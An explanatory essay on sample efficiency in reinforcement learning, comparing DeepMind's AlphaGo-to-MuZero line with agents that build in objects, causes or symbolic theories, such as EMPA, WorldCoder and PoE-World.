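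Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one long stream of experience. Chatbots of the time typically carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. The kind of health assistant they propose would track someone's sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. It could also recommend something that might take a year to help.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards grounded in the environment, which measure what an action caused. An expert's mark for a cake recipe is only a prediction, whereas the opinion of somebody who has eaten the cake is grounded, even though it also comes from a person. To keep such agents under a user's control, Silver and Sutton suggest a network that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's later satisfaction would then adjust how these measurements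 are combined. They expect this to correct many badly chosen rewards, but they do not guarantee it.

Finally, Silver and Sutton propose that agents should not have to plan in human concepts. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which an agent that only imitates people cannot do. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents plan with a world model that they keep correcting from experience, and they doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They acknowledge that agents that move beyond human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

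Silver left Google DeepMind and is now testing the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) gives the company's stated mission as creating a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The April 2026 financing valued the company at $5.1 billion and was Europe's largest seed round yet. Huang and Lin, writing for one of the lead investors in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the system will have no pre-training, so it would begin without even the human proofs that AlphaProof had. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, has also invested. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar. That agent needed human games as well as reinforcement, so the new plan is stricter about human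 data than their earlier one. Investors take the plan seriously, but their funding is not evidence that it works.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The best evidence for this side is a series of four DeepMind programs, each designed with less human knowledge than the one before. All four used tree search and convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every point of a board or image.

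| Program | Removed | Kept | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | Human games, hand-made inputs, rules, symmetries of the board | 30 million positions from human games, then self-play | Beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made inputs | Rules, symmetries | 4.9 million games in three days | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 |
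| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, search settings tuned to one game | Rules, inputs and outputs shaped like the board | 21 million games of Go, 44 million of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) | Beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40; beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws; beat the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, board-shaped inputs | One million training batches of 2,048 examples for each board game | Slightly stronger than AlphaZero in Go; matched it in chess and shogi |

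DeepMind also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's purely to copy human moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within a day. This is close to a direct test of Sutton's claim that human knowledge helps early and later limits progress. However, the copying network never practised against itself, so the experiment shows only the limits of imitation. A program that learned first from human games and then from self-play might have done better than either.

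The way AlphaZero learns shows why so little outside data was enough. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a value, v, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations through a tree of possible future positions. It favours moves that look good and that it has not yet tried often. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead. When the game ends with result z, training adjusts the weights to reduce

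(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term pushes the network to predict the result, and the second pushes it to propose the moves that the search preferred. Every position therefore comes with its own advice about which moves are good, whereas basic policy gradient has to spread one final result over the whole game. AlphaZero gets this advice from computation and its knowledge of the rules.

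The search is also selective. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish.

Strength rose or held steady at every step in the series, but removing knowledge was never the only change. A Go position has eight equivalent forms under rotation and reflection, and AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight. AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, and in training it played about four times as many games as the version of AlphaGo Zero it beat. It may have needed some of those extra games to learn what AlphaGo Zero got from the symmetries, but the training procedures differed in other ways too, so the match result can't confirm this. The series therefore supports Sutton's view on final strength, but gives no reason to think that removing knowledge makes an agent learn from fewer games.

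MuZero went furthest. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations)
(rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)
(pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

The function h turns what the agent has seen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Given that state and a possible move, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, f predicts good moves and the value. Training compares these predictions with what actually happened over five steps. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

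AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero had to learn all of this, although the environment still supplied the legal moves for the position actually on the board. In Go, MuZero with its learned model played as well as a program with a perfect model, even when it searched for 100 times longer than in training.

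This step also made the agent harder to interpret. AlphaZero's search tree consists of real positions, so a person can replay on a board a line that the program considered. In MuZero's tree the moves still have names, but the positions they lead to are lists of numbers with no stated meaning. Such numbers can sometimes be interpreted, since researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, but this took separate research. By the test of decomposability, the designers removed the most interpretable part of the agent without weakening its play.

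### When a high step count is a low price

Someone who plays ten games of chess a day for 50 years will play 182,500 games. AlphaZero played 44 million, about 240 times as many, in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 games per second. It could do this because it spent only 40 milliseconds on each move and DeepMind had 5,000 specialised processors generating games in parallel. In Atari, MuZero's standard training run took 12 hours and used 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

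Whether such trial counts matter depends on the price of a trial. Suppose one method needs ten million trials and no expert knowledge. Another needs only 10,000 trials, but engineers must spend $200,000 building in their knowledge. If a trial costs a tenth of a cent, the first method costs $10,000 and the second slightly more than $200,000. If a trial costs a dollar, the first costs $10 million and the second $210,000. The two methods cost the same at about two cents per trial. Cheaper computation lowers the price of simulated trials, so the first method becomes the less expensive choice for more simulated tasks.

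It does much less for trials in the physical world. A robot arm that takes ten seconds per attempt would need 14 years to make as many attempts as AlphaZero played games of chess. A thousand arms would need about five days, but someone would have to buy and repair them. Physical trials can also do harm that a lost game of Go cannot, such as killing a patient with a wrong dose. Silver and Sutton concede that new drugs will still need real trials that take time, and suggest that such delays might naturally limit how fast AI improves itself. They also say that the reinforcement learning agents of the 2010s failed to move from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world.

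MuZero does not need a simulator to plan, but it still needs a great deal of practice in the task itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a version that searches old games again with its latest network, which gives it fresh training targets without new play. With 200 million frames per Atari game, 1% of the standard amount, this version reached a median human-normalised score of 731%, compared with 2,041% for standard MuZero. Both versions took 12 hours to train. However, 200 million frames is still 500 times the Atari 100k budget.

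Sutton's own view of the world makes the problem more pressing. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning while they operate. Sequoia Capital's podcast summary, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents must keep updating their approximations. If so, agents will have to learn many things from real steps, which are harder to collect than simulated ones. The board games give no evidence about that situation, because each had a perfect simulator. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. He argues for agents that learn from experience, but he seems to agree with his critics that present algorithms waste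 much of it.

### How much the designers still built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that people had designed the tree search and the convolutional network rather than having the program learn them from data. He thought AlphaZero's success showed what learning can do when it starts with a lot of well-chosen structure, and that AI researchers should pay more attention to which structure to build in.

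Silver and colleagues list the domain knowledge that AlphaZero used. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate games and to encode facts such as castling rights and how pieces move. Its inputs and outputs were grids that matched the board. The designers also scaled the random noise in its choices to the typical number of legal moves, and cut off chess and shogi games that went on too long. The list leaves out tree search and convolution, the parts that Marcus stressed, presumably because they are not knowledge of any particular game.

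Search mattered far more than some other parts of this structure. When the team replaced the grid-shaped output for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version of MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with Q-learning in place of search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Marcus is therefore right, at least about search, that the agents depended on machinery they had not learned.

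Sutton's side can reply that this machinery is general. *The Bitter Lesson* recommends building in search and learning, and it notes without criticism that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. AlphaZero partly supports this reply, because the same kind of network learned both Go and chess, although convolution suits chess less well. A pattern of stones in Go means much the same anywhere on the board, whereas in chess pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. But convolution is still an assumption about space, and Sutton names space and symmetries among the things that programmers should not build in. Applying his advice therefore requires knowing which assumptions count as general.

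Sutton describes general-purpose methods as those that "continue to scale with increased computation". If that is the definition, it is unsurprising that general methods do best in the long run, because a method that stops improving no longer counts as general. The definition also does not help a researcher choose between two designs today, because the researcher cannot yet know which one will keep improving.

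A better definition of generality is how little people have to change when the task changes. Chess and shogi programs need different piece values but can use the same tree search. By this definition, AlphaZero's learning method was general, but people had to supply new rules and encodings for each game. They had to supply less for MuZero, which could learn the rules for its search. To avoid hindsight, someone should choose the test tasks after the designers have frozen the program. Because this definition doesn't depend on success, it leaves open whether the more general program performs better.

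Such a count depends on the range of tasks. MuZero's kind of tree search covers chess and Atari, but Schrittwieser and colleagues say it does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Convolution works for images but would be useless for a spreadsheet whose columns are in arbitrary order. The assumption that the world contains separate objects that continue to exist when out of sight would apply unchanged to a warehouse robot and most video games. It could therefore be at least as general as convolution, even though Sutton lists objects among the things to leave out.

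## The case for building in objects, causes and goals

From early infancy, people expect the world to contain lasting objects, and some cognitive scientists think this is a large part of why people learn new games so fast. They argue that to learn as quickly, an agent needs similar expectations about objects, what causes what, and what other agents are trying to do.

### What people bring to a new game

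Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, call people's earliest knowledge "start-up software". Infants expect objects to persist, to be solid and to hold together (intuitive physics), and they understand that other people have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). A child who watches an expert play a video game can assume that the character on the screen wants to gain reward and avoid harm. The child can then work out from the character's movements which things are good and which are dangerous, without touching any of them.

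Lake and colleagues distinguish pattern recognition from model building. A pattern recogniser such as DQN finds features of the screen that tend to appear before it scores points. A model builder learns what causes what and uses that knowledge to explain, imagine and plan. Lake and colleagues think human learning is mainly model building, with pattern recognition to speed it up.

Their example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo and must reach it before time runs out. After 50 million steps, about 500 times the practice of the human tester, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's result, even though the game gives points for each new floe. A later version reached 83%, but it learned slowly. It was below 3.5% after two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.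 Two of the paper's authors watched an expert for two minutes, then practised, and both beat the tester's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes. This was an informal trial by two people with a stake in the answer, so it shows that such fast learning is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is.

People can also switch goals. Someone who understands Frostbite can try to get the lowest possible score, beat a friend by a narrow margin, or touch every floe exactly once. DQN would need substantial retraining for each goal, because its action values combine what happens next with how many points it earns. An agent with a world model that keeps the two separate can pursue a new goal as soon as it is given one.

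More recent work suggests that beginners do simulate what might happen, but only a little way ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a computer model of a novice who runs quick, shallow simulations. The model predicted how people judged unfamiliar strategy games drawn from a set of 121, and it matched their moves better than models that used either more computation or less.

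A reviewer of Lake and colleagues objected that it is unfair to compare DQN with people, who have years of experience. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that this was their point, because people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either. They leave open whether the start-up software is innate or learned in infancy, and accept that a network might acquire it from related tasks. Their argument therefore concerns what an agent should know before a task begins. Sutton could accept this argument and still deny that programmers should write that knowledge by hand.

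### Removing the cues from a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this prior knowledge helps players. In their browser game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, fetches a key and opens a door. The only reward comes at the end. They redrew the game several times, each time hiding some cue but keeping the same layout and shortest path. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

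| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangerous things | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
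| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing about specific objects helped people. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. General cues mattered more, and people lost the most time when they couldn't tell which things were objects or when things that looked different behaved the same. When everything was hidden, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20-minute average may therefore be too low.

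Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these expectations in roughly the order of their importance in the game. A notion of objects appears by two months, grouping by similarity at three to five months, and rapid recognition of particular kinds of object at 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea of start-up software, although a ranking of a few cues in one game is thin evidence.

The redrawn games might have been harder to see, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning agent with a curiosity bonus. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for the agent. Hiding the meanings, the objects or the walkable surfaces made no significant difference, but the agent took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. They attribute this slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which is built to treat similar-looking things alike.

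The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much of the human advantage comes from these cues. In a first, simple game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when new textures hid what the objects were. The agent needed about 4 million either way, so the gap shrank from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding every visual cue slowed people down elevenfold. The same slowdown in the simple game would still have left a gap of about 120-fold. Combining the two games is crude, but it suggests that visual knowledge of objects is only part of the explanation. Players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the character left and that games have goals. They may also have learned more from each attempt.

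Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### How structure shrinks the problem

There is also a mathematical reason to expect savings from objects, and it does not depend on human psychology. Suppose a game has five objects, each of which can be in 20 positions. Together they have

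20⁵ = 3,200,000

joint states, and a learner with no further knowledge has to find out what follows each of them, for every action. Now suppose that each object's next position depends only on its own position and that of one other object. There are 20² = 400 cases for each object, so

5 × 20² = 2,000

cases per action are enough, which is 1,600 times fewer. Each step also fills in one case for every object at once. In the best arrangement, 400 steps would therefore show the agent all 2,000 cases.

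Theorists call a task of this kind a factored Markov decision process. The probability of the next state is a product of small factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | s[Z₁], a) × P₂(s₂′ | s[Z₂], a) × …

Here sᵢ′ is the next value of variable i, and s[Zᵢ] is the few current values that influence it. A sixth object would raise the number of joint states to 64 million, but the number of cases only to 2,400. The saving shrinks quickly as each object depends on more of the others. If each of the five depended on two others, there would be 40,000 cases, and if each depended on all the others, there would be no saving.

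Kearns and Koller (1999), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, proved that an agent can exploit this. The experience it needs grows as a polynomial in the number of entries in the small tables, and that number can be exponentially smaller than the number of states. Their algorithm treats a case as known once it has seen it often enough. It then calculates whether it can earn close to the best reward using known cases alone. If it can't, there must be a plan that is likely to reach an unknown case soon, and the algorithm follows that plan. The agent with the notebook in the combination lock worked in much the same way.

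Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, tightened the result. They measure regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. For any algorithm that has to work on every task, some task with S states and A actions forces a regret of at least order √(SAT) after T steps. If the state consists of m parts with K possible values each, and each part depends on only ζ variables, their algorithms keep regret to the order of

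τm√(K^(ζ+1) T)

where τ is the length of an episode and logarithmic terms are left out. The number of states is Kᵐ, so the number of parts has moved out of the exponent and become a simple multiplier. Their example is a production line on which each machine affects only its neighbours. Ten machines with five conditions each have almost 10 million joint states, but at most 10 × 5³ = 1,250 cases.

Both results assume that somebody gives the agent the graph of which variables influence which. Kearns and Koller think this is often reasonable because people usually understand a domain that well. But if the graph omits one machine's effect on another, the agent will keep averaging over that effect however much experience it collects. Other researchers have since worked on algorithms that learn the graph too. Both results also assume a separate method for planning, which can remain a very hard computation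 even when structure removes most of the need for experience. Osband and Van Roy note that finding the best policy can take exponentially long even when the description of the task is short.

The saving comes from leaving information out of each object's table, and doesn't require the tables to be readable. A designer could replace each table with a small neural network and keep much of the saving.

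### Rules for kinds of object

A factored table still learns about each object and each position separately. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) went further by sorting objects into classes and attaching the rules to the classes. In its main test, a taxi moves around a grid, picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. An ordinary agent has to learn which directions are blocked separately for each square. The object-oriented agent learns that the taxi cannot move north when a wall touches its north side, a rule that holds for every wall on every map.

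The algorithm describes each situation by the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a wall to the west and whether the passenger is aboard. Suppose the taxi moves one square east from a situation coded 1001001, and later does the same from one coded 1000001. Only the fourth answer (a wall to the west) differs, so it cannot matter for moving east. The algorithm replaces it with an asterisk, giving 100*001. A few such comparisons leave little besides the true condition for moving east.

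The factored agent used for comparison explored in a similar way and was given the dependency graph in advance, so the test isolates what classes add to a factored state. On a 5-by-5 grid with 500 states, the object-oriented agent needed 529 steps to learn the best policy from six test positions, and the factored agent needed 1,676. On a 10-by-10 grid with 7,200 states, they needed 821 and 19,866 steps respectively. The larger grid had about 14 times as many states, and the factored agent needed 12 times as much experience to learn it, but the object-oriented agent needed only 1.6 times as much.

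Diuk and colleagues also tried the first screen of Pitfall, a commercial Atari game, using a simple program to find objects in the image by colour. The agent learned the screen in 494 actions and could then cross it in 94, the fewest possible. Its rules are easy to read, so the world model is decomposable. One rule, for example, is that walking right has no effect when a wall touches the man's right side.

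This success depended on the designers, who supplied the types of object and the relations between them, and added diagonal contact specifically so that the agent could represent stepping on and off ladders. The learning method also works only where the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) extended the approach to a broader range of tasks. In both the taxi world and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the agent could apply what it had learned about how one task worked to another task without new practice.

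### EMPA, an agent that infers the rules

EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which dates from 2021, is the best-known attempt to give an agent knowledge of objects, causes and goals. Its designers call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning because the world model is a symbolic theory of the game. A list of publications from MIT includes what appears to be the journal version, *Human-level learning of complex novel tasks as theory-based modelling, exploration and planning*, published in May 2026.

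EMPA plays games written in the Video Game Description Language, in which a short text file defines an entire game. The first part of the file lists the kinds of object and how each one moves, such as staying put, wandering at random, flying in a straight line, chasing or fleeing. The second part specifies what happens when two objects touch. For example, the line "avatar wall > stepBack" means that the player's character stops at walls. The third part states when the game ends, usually when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero. EMPA does not see this file and has to reconstruct it from play.

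It scores candidate rules with Bayes' theorem:

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules)

At the start, all candidate rule sets are equally probable. Suppose a blue block moves one square to the right four times in a row. A block that flies steadily to the right is certain to do this, while one that wanders at random, choosing each time between staying put and moving in one of four directions, does it with probability (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Just by watching these four moves, the agent can conclude that steady flight is 625 times as probable as wandering.

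Collisions are even more informative, because EMPA assumes that any two kinds of object always affect each other in the same way. One collision is therefore usually enough to learn the rule. When a later collision contradicts the rule, EMPA searches for the smallest condition that would explain the exception, for example, that a door opens only if the player holds a key.

This reduces exploration to a short list of experiments. EMPA plans to make each pair of object kinds touch if it has not yet seen them interact. A game with six kinds has only 15 such pairs, even if the board can be arranged in millions of ways. If the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts again, since a key might change what happens at a door or a wall. EMPA also tries to remove every object of each kind where it can, in case that ends the game.

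To reach these goals, EMPA tries out sequences of actions in a simulation of the game. Most sequences don't reach a goal, so it also gives credit for partial progress. If it has to collect all the diamonds, collecting one is a subgoal, and moving closer to the nearest diamond earns less credit. The search skips imagined states that contain nothing new. In long-range mode, it covers up to 1,000 states at first, and the limit doubles after repeated failures. EMPA then carries out its plan, but replans if its character is not where it predicted or a nearby dangerous object has moved unexpectedly.

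In a game based on Zelda, EMPA learned after several dozen steps that walls block movement and spiders kill. After a few hundred, it had found the key. It then tested everything again while holding the key, and about a hundred steps later it had learned that the key's only effect was to make the door win the level. On a new map, it could immediately plan a path to the key and then to the door.

### Ninety games against people

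The designers started with 27 games, 17 of them from an earlier competition, and altered the rules to bring the total to 90. They recruited 300 people, who played six games each, so 20 people played each game. All the objects appeared as plain coloured blocks, which removed the meanings of the pictures, as in one of Dubey's versions. People could still see what was an object and which objects were alike, the cues that mattered most in Dubey's study.

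On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of the average person's. Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces the upward bias in its targets, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. People and EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times before avoiding them, whereas Double DQN typically did so hundreds or thousands of times. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested EMPA again alongside reasoning models and also found it much closer to people than deep reinforcement learning agents were.

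A factor of ten is a generous margin, since where a person needs 500 actions, EMPA could take anywhere from about 50 to 5,000 and still fall within it. On two games, one of them Sokoban, fewer than three of EMPA's ten runs scored above zero. The comparison also favours EMPA because it counts actions and ignores thinking time. EMPA's games paused until it made each move, while people's games kept running, and it could compute for up to 24 hours per game.

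The designers also removed parts of EMPA to see which ones it needed. In some versions they replaced its planned experiments with random actions, and in others they took away the subgoals, the credit for getting closer, or the rule for skipping familiar states. Changes to exploration or planning left the agent unable to win many games, with failure rates comparable to Double DQN's. A good language for rules was not enough, because an agent that can infer a rule from one collision gains little if random moves never cause the collision. EMPA's exploration and planning also depend on that language, since its experiments and subgoals are defined by kinds of object. The tests therefore do not show how much a neural agent would gain from better exploration alone.

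### What EMPA already knew

EMPA receives a list of objects with their kinds and positions, while Double DQN received images, so some of the gap between them arises because Double DQN had to learn to recognise objects. Finding plain coloured blocks in an image is not hard, as the simple program for Pitfall suggests, but finding objects in a photograph is harder. EMPA's designers also specified which object it controlled, how that object moved and which objects were walls. They say that EMPA could learn these things with a larger search, which is plausible for walls, since there are many of them and they never move. Giving Double DQN the same list of objects would show how much of the gap remains.

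The second, more serious objection is that EMPA looks for rules in the same language people had used to write the games. It considers only 14 types of interaction, such as bouncing, teleporting and destroying, so choosing one takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. With one rule for each of 15 pairs, the whole table of contacts would take about 57 bits. Real games are somewhat more complicated, because a pair can have several rules and some rules have conditions, but EMPA still had very little left to learn once the language was in place. Botos and colleagues call the language a "hand-coded ontology".

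The fit is close but not perfect. In the original version of the game Avoidgeorge, the player wins by keeping the citizens calm for 500 steps, but EMPA can represent only endings in which some count reaches zero. EMPA also assumes that contact between objects has fixed effects. If a door opened at random half the time, EMPA would keep looking for a nonexistent condition that determined when it opened. People make the same assumption but can give it up when it fails.

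EMPA's designers reply that they are modelling a learner who already has this knowledge, as people do before they pick up a new game. They want to explain how such a learner can get so far in a few minutes. They leave open where the knowledge comes from and whether a machine could acquire it from experience alone. They accept that agents with less built in might do as well, and that their own approach might not work where its hypotheses fit the world less closely.

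This is a good reply as psychology, since nobody thinks that adults learn what an object is while playing their first level. It helps less in deciding which kind of agent learns more from each piece of experience, because that comparison has to take built-in knowledge into account. EMPA's results show how much an agent can gain from correct assumptions and the means to use them, but not that an agent with a symbolic theory learns faster than a network with equally good assumptions would.

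A separate benefit of the symbols is that a person can read the theory. If EMPA has wrongly inferred that spiders are harmless, the mistake is visible in its list of rules. But EMPA as a whole is not simulatable, because working out its next move by hand would mean searching through hundreds of imagined states.

A richer language for theories would fit more worlds, but it would also make the right theory harder to find. EMPA can keep track of its hypotheses because there are few of them for each kind of object and each pair. If a theory could be any program of ten instructions drawn from a vocabulary of 100, there would be 10²⁰ candidates, far too many to score one by one. Several recent agents use a language model to write the candidate programs, so only a few need testing. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) expects the combination of language, probabilistic programs and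 Bayesian models to achieve a lot.

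## Agents whose knowledge is a program written by a language model

Researchers who use a language model to write an agent's candidate programs think people need not write the explicit structure by hand. For example, given a few moments of play from a game with ladders, the language model writes a candidate rule for how ladders work, and the agent keeps the rule if it fits what happens.

Having a language model write the program partly answers Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge, since the language model acquired its knowledge by general learning on a huge scale. Some researchers have it write a program that predicts the world, and a planner then uses those predictions to choose actions. Others have it write the policy itself.

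### WorldCoder

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write an agent's world model. The agent first acts at random for at least ten steps. It then shows GPT-4 some recorded transitions and asks for two Python functions, one that returns the next state for any state and action, and one that returns the reward for a given goal. If the code fails to reproduce part of the record, the agent sends back the failing cases and GPT-4 debugs the code. A planner then searches the simulated world for actions that lead to reward.

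The program also has to be optimistic: according to its own predictions, some sequence of actions must reach the goal. Before the agent has earned anything, many programs fit the record, and this condition selects the hopeful ones. If the task is to open a door with a key, GPT-4 might write a reward function that pays for touching the key. That is wrong, but it sends the agent to the key, and the agent can correct the program afterwards. Tang and colleagues prove that such an agent reaches its goal within

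D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart, by the shortest route. K is roughly the number of observations that can each rule out a program that all the others allow. With D = 30 and K = 10, the limit is 330 actions. The proof assumes a world without chance, a perfect planner, and a program that always meets both conditions, which GPT-4 cannot guarantee.

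In Sokoban, where most of EMPA's runs scored nothing, WorldCoder built a working model from 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. WorldCoder could not solve very hard levels, such as those with five or more boxes, because planning became too difficult. Writing the program cost about $15 in GPT-4 usage, and the agent could then play without calling GPT-4 again.

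Tang and colleagues accept that GPT-4 almost certainly had prior knowledge of Sokoban, but they offer two pieces of evidence that this does not fully explain the agent's success. When GPT-4 chose the moves directly, it solved only 15% of basic levels. And when they added a pair of teleporters that stop working if a box blocks one of them, the agent learned that rule too.

Later work has improved on parts of this design. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used tree search to guide the language model as it writes and debugs the program. TheoryCoder-2, the agent in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), also has the language model write reusable high-level concepts to plan with, and it learned from significantly less experience than WorldCoder.

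### PoE-World and its many small rules

WorldCoder's world model is a single program, which becomes hard to write when a game has many interacting parts. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) splits the model into hundreds of short Python programs, called experts, that each cover a single effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, one expert makes the player drift left when standing still on a conveyor belt, and another makes the player rise by 6 pixels per step after pressing the jump button on a platform.

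The agent turns each rule into a probability distribution. The jump rule puts most of its probability on a rise of 6 and a little on every other value. If the player has not pressed the button, the rule spreads its probability evenly. It also does so for anything it doesn't mention, such as the position of an enemy. The world model multiplies the distributions together:

p(next observation | history) ∝ ∏ pᵢ(next observation | history)^θᵢ

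Here pᵢ is the distribution from rule i, θᵢ is the rule's weight, and ∝ means the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. The model treats each property of each object as independent given the history, so the agent can rescale each property's distribution separately.

Suppose the player is on a platform and presses jump, and only three vertical velocities are possible. The jump rule has weight 2. A second rule, with weight 1, predicts that a player on a platform stays at the same height.

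| Next vertical velocity | Jump rule | Platform rule | Jump rule² × platform rule | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 up | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 4 down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The model predicts a jump. With equal weights, jumping and staying level would each have had a probability of 0.47. If the player had not pressed the button, the jump rule would have given each value a probability of one-third. Equal probabilities have no effect after rescaling, so the platform rule alone would have set the probability of staying level at 0.8.

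The agent chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. If the player in the recording always rises after pressing jump, the jump rule gains weight over the platform rule. A rule with weight 0 has no effect, because any number to the power 0 is 1, and the agent deletes rules whose weight falls below 0.01. The language model can therefore propose rules that may be wrong. If a player touching both a ladder and an unknown object starts to climb, the model can write one rule that attributes the climbing to the ladder and another that attributes it to the object, and later observations will favour one of them. WorldCoder cannot reduce the weight of one faulty part of its program in this way. In Montezuma's Revenge, its program let the player fly around the map and gave it bullets that do not exist in the game.

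Learning starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play. For each type of object, GPT-4o describes possible causes of each change in plain English, then turns each cause into code. The agent fits weights to these rules, deletes the weak rules and starts to play. It repeats the process as new observations arrive. For Montezuma's Revenge, this produced more than 4,000 lines of code, compared with fewer than 100 from WorldCoder. It is unclear whether a person can understand a program of that length. The language model also writes constraints that rule out physically impossible predictions. For example, the player's feet must line up with the top of a platform.

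The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 actions to reach. With eight possible actions at each step, that makes 8¹⁰⁰ sequences, too many to search. PoE-World's planner therefore works first with contacts between objects. It uses the world model to check whether a player touching one object, such as a platform, could reach another, such as a ladder. It then finds the shortest chain of contacts that ends at the key, which gives the reward, and plans the actions for each link. If a link fails in the real game, the agent updates the world model, removes the link and looks for another route.

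### Scores on the original and altered games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the agent on Pong, Montezuma's Revenge and an altered version of each. The altered Pong has three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge has a new map with more ladders and skulls to jump over. PoE-World received no demonstration of the altered games and started from the world model it had built for the originals.

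| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder's model with PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World, at most 3,000 steps after the demonstration | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

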